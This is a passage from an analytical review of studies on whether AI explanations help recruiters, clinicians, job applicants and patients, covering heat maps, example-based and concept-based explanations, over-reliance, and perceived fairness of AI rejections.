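For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years observing developers build a hiring model for a large international organization. The developers first intended to leave out the recruiters' expertise because they expected the data to identify good candidates better than experts could. But working closely with the model made the recruiters think about how they judged candidates, and what they said led the developers to combine the data with some of that expertise.

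Like the lung specialists, these recruiters questioned their own judgment because of a model. But they had many months to do so and could talk to the people building the model. A recruiter who buys a finished ranking tool has neither advantage. The study therefore supports involving recruiters in development more than adding reasons to a ranking. It did not test whether the organization hired better people as a result.

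Language models now do some of the screening. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Some had a first interview with a recruiter, some with a voice program that used a language model, and some could choose between the two. Recruiters made all hiring decisions. Compared with applicants interviewed by recruiters, those interviewed by the program received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to still be employed there after a month.

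As in MASAI, the random assignment tested a system rather than an explanation. The program conducted the conversation, but recruiters made the decision and could assess the applicant's own answers. Assessing those answers is a different task from reading a ranking of resumes and a paragraph of reasons for it. Neither of these hiring studies shows whether busy recruiters check a language model's reasons against the resume or just accept them.

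### Heat maps, examples and medical concepts

Surveys of clinicians and reviews of earlier studies cover far more kinds of explanation than the field studies. The 2026 review collected 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of predictions from medical images, including some of the experiments already described. It recorded whether explanations appeared to help with each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
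|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" refers mainly to whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six studies tested this directly, and their results were evenly divided.

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the benefit of explanations. They include the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons described earlier, in which most of the improvement came from the predictions and less than one point from the heat maps. According to the review, 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the explanations were incorrect.

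Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten participants. The authors rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and eight a low risk. These add up to 52, so the authors must have counted one study twice or mistyped a number. A low rating doesn't mean a study measured diagnoses. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions, and another was the Covid-19 deployment, whose authors warn that their sample was not random and that physicians could decline to answer.

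The review compares three types of explanation. Heat maps and other feature attributions appeared in 37 studies, and clinicians often liked them, but the better studies found little improvement in accuracy. According to the review, example-based explanations, tested in 11 studies, were the most consistently helpful, and concept-based explanations, which appeared in six, are promising. Concept-based explanations express a prediction through features that clinicians recognize, such as an anatomical landmark.

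There is fairly good evidence against relying on heat maps to protect clinicians from a model's errors. The review describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because the explanations were designed by hand, but the result agrees with Jabbour and colleagues' finding that heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

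The evidence that examples work better is much weaker. The largest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants. None were medical experts, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. They saw either counterfactual images, which were edited to change the model's prediction, or one of two kinds of heat map. They understood the counterfactuals better than the heat maps, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. A radiologist may not need an edited X-ray to see what a healthy lung looks like, so the result may not apply to experts.

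Studies of example-based explanations with clinicians were smaller. In one, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another, ten clinicians did better with arguments for and against a diagnosis than with a single prediction. But in a third, six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions after seeing typical examples and scores for medical attributes. The review discusses the third study under heat maps, although its own table lists the method as example-based. Counting it as example-based would make the results for examples less consistent. In the experiment with 220 physicians described earlier, marked regions also worked better than similar cases when the advice was correct.

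The largest study of concept-based explanations covered 46 clinicians in six hospitals, who judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they read the scans more accurately. Two studies of prostate scans appear to offer a more direct comparison, though both were tiny and their designs differed. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly because these often highlighted the wrong place. In the other, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with concept-based explanations.

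The review also leaves out Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment, which found no clear effect of concept-based explanations on accuracy. That experiment was more than twice as large as the biggest concept-based study in the review. Hospitals don't yet have good evidence for choosing one of the three families over another, though researchers have good reason to compare them directly, with the same clinicians and the same predictions.

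### Useful explanations, according to clinicians

Many evaluations ask clinicians whether they find an explanation useful, assuming that a useful explanation will affect what they do. Nagendran and colleagues tested this assumption in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. For some patients, the doctors also saw a dose suggested by AI, with or without an explanation.

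The suggestions changed the doctors' doses, but the explanations did not change them any further. The researchers found no detectable relationship between how useful a doctor said the explanations were and how much they influenced that doctor's prescriptions, though with 86 doctors they could have missed a weak relationship. Nicolson and colleagues did find that explanations helped most where clinicians called them helpful, but they had only ten participants.

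An explanation can also influence doctors without improving their decisions. If the suggested dose is dangerous, the best explanation is one that leads the doctor to reject it. A later experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review, used eye tracking to record where physicians looked. They paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so even an explanation that clearly reveals a mistake may go unnoticed.

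Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of output, their actual understanding often differed from what they reported. In another study, ten clinicians deciding whether patients needed hospital care went along with the model 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions.

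Similar patterns appear beyond medical images. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of software that supports clinical decisions. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses, but often required more mental effort. Most evaluations included fewer than 25 clinicians.

Research teams often choose what to measure without a common standard. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, which examined 82 studies of explanations from working models. They excluded experiments in which people had simulated the AI, because a simulation can hide the limitations of real explanation methods. This was a sensible precaution, as the hand-drawn boxes in the chest X-ray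 experiment showed, but researchers need simulations when they want to control exactly which predictions are wrong.

### Applicants and patients

Researchers usually ask rejected applicants whether the process seemed fair, since applicants don't choose whom to hire. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues report a 2025 experiment with 921 working-age Austrians. Participants imagined applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having a rather unpleasant interview and receiving a rejection letter. Either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter interviewed them and made the decision. Half of the letters gave a reason: the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

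Participants rated four aspects of the process from 1 to 5, with higher numbers being better.

| | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Personal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Willingness to recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

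Giving a reason made rejection by AI seem about as fair as an unexplained rejection by a person. The effect was moderate, and even the highest average rating was well below the middle of the scale, perhaps because participants had also imagined an unpleasant interview. When a person made the decision, a reason raised the perceived fairness of the outcome by only 0.05 points, which was not significant, although Malin and colleagues write in their abstract that reasons helped whether the decision came from AI or a person.

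These ratings measure whether applicants feel fairly treated, not whether they can contest the decision. The letter described the successful candidates but not how the AI had assessed the applicant. Someone with 16 years of experience might suspect a mistake but could not tell whether the software had overlooked part of her resume or judged her interview badly. A false reason might also have improved the ratings just as much. A company could therefore make applicants feel better without giving them anything they could use in an appeal.

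A company's claims about its software can also make applicants feel worse. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people completed an online job application and learned that they had been accepted or rejected. Some read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. They saw the decision as fairer when a hiring manager made it, with or without an algorithm, but as less fair when an algorithm decided alone. Giving a specific reason, such as a missing qualification, seemed to help.

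One of the researchers, Cameron Piercy, concludes that the less companies say about their use of AI, the better they will probably do, whether or not that is just. He agrees that employers should be open about it but points out that openness exposes them to lawsuits. His advice shows why perceived fairness is a poor guide to what the law should require. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her may feel fairly treated, but she can't challenge the software's decision.

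Studies of patients and the public have more often examined how much they value explanations compared with accuracy. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues convened two 18-member citizens' juries in the United Kingdom. Over five days, the jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants and handling criminal offenders. They chose among systems that were more accurate or easier to explain.

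The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for the two medical uses, but considered explanations at least as important for hiring and criminal justice. They thought reasons would help people improve their prospects and others find and correct bias. This matches the purposes set out earlier, since an applicant may use a reason to prepare for the next job, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. The votes of 36 jurors can't establish what the British public thinks, but the jurors had much more time to consider the question than people answering an ordinary survey.

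A Danish survey suggests patients still want reasons in medicine. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 people to choose between hypothetical systems with different features. Whether a physician had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, and whether someone could explain the decision accounted for 27.3%. Testing for discrimination accounted for 14.8%. These weights depend on the options respondents saw. If all the systems are fairly accurate, for example, accuracy will have little effect on the choice.

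None of this work with applicants, jurors or patients tested whether an explanation helps someone overturn a wrong decision. To test this, researchers could plant a mistake in applicants' assessments, such as leaving out two years of work experience. They could then give some applicants a general reason, others a list of the information used and others a counterfactual, and count how many in each group found the mistake and got it corrected.
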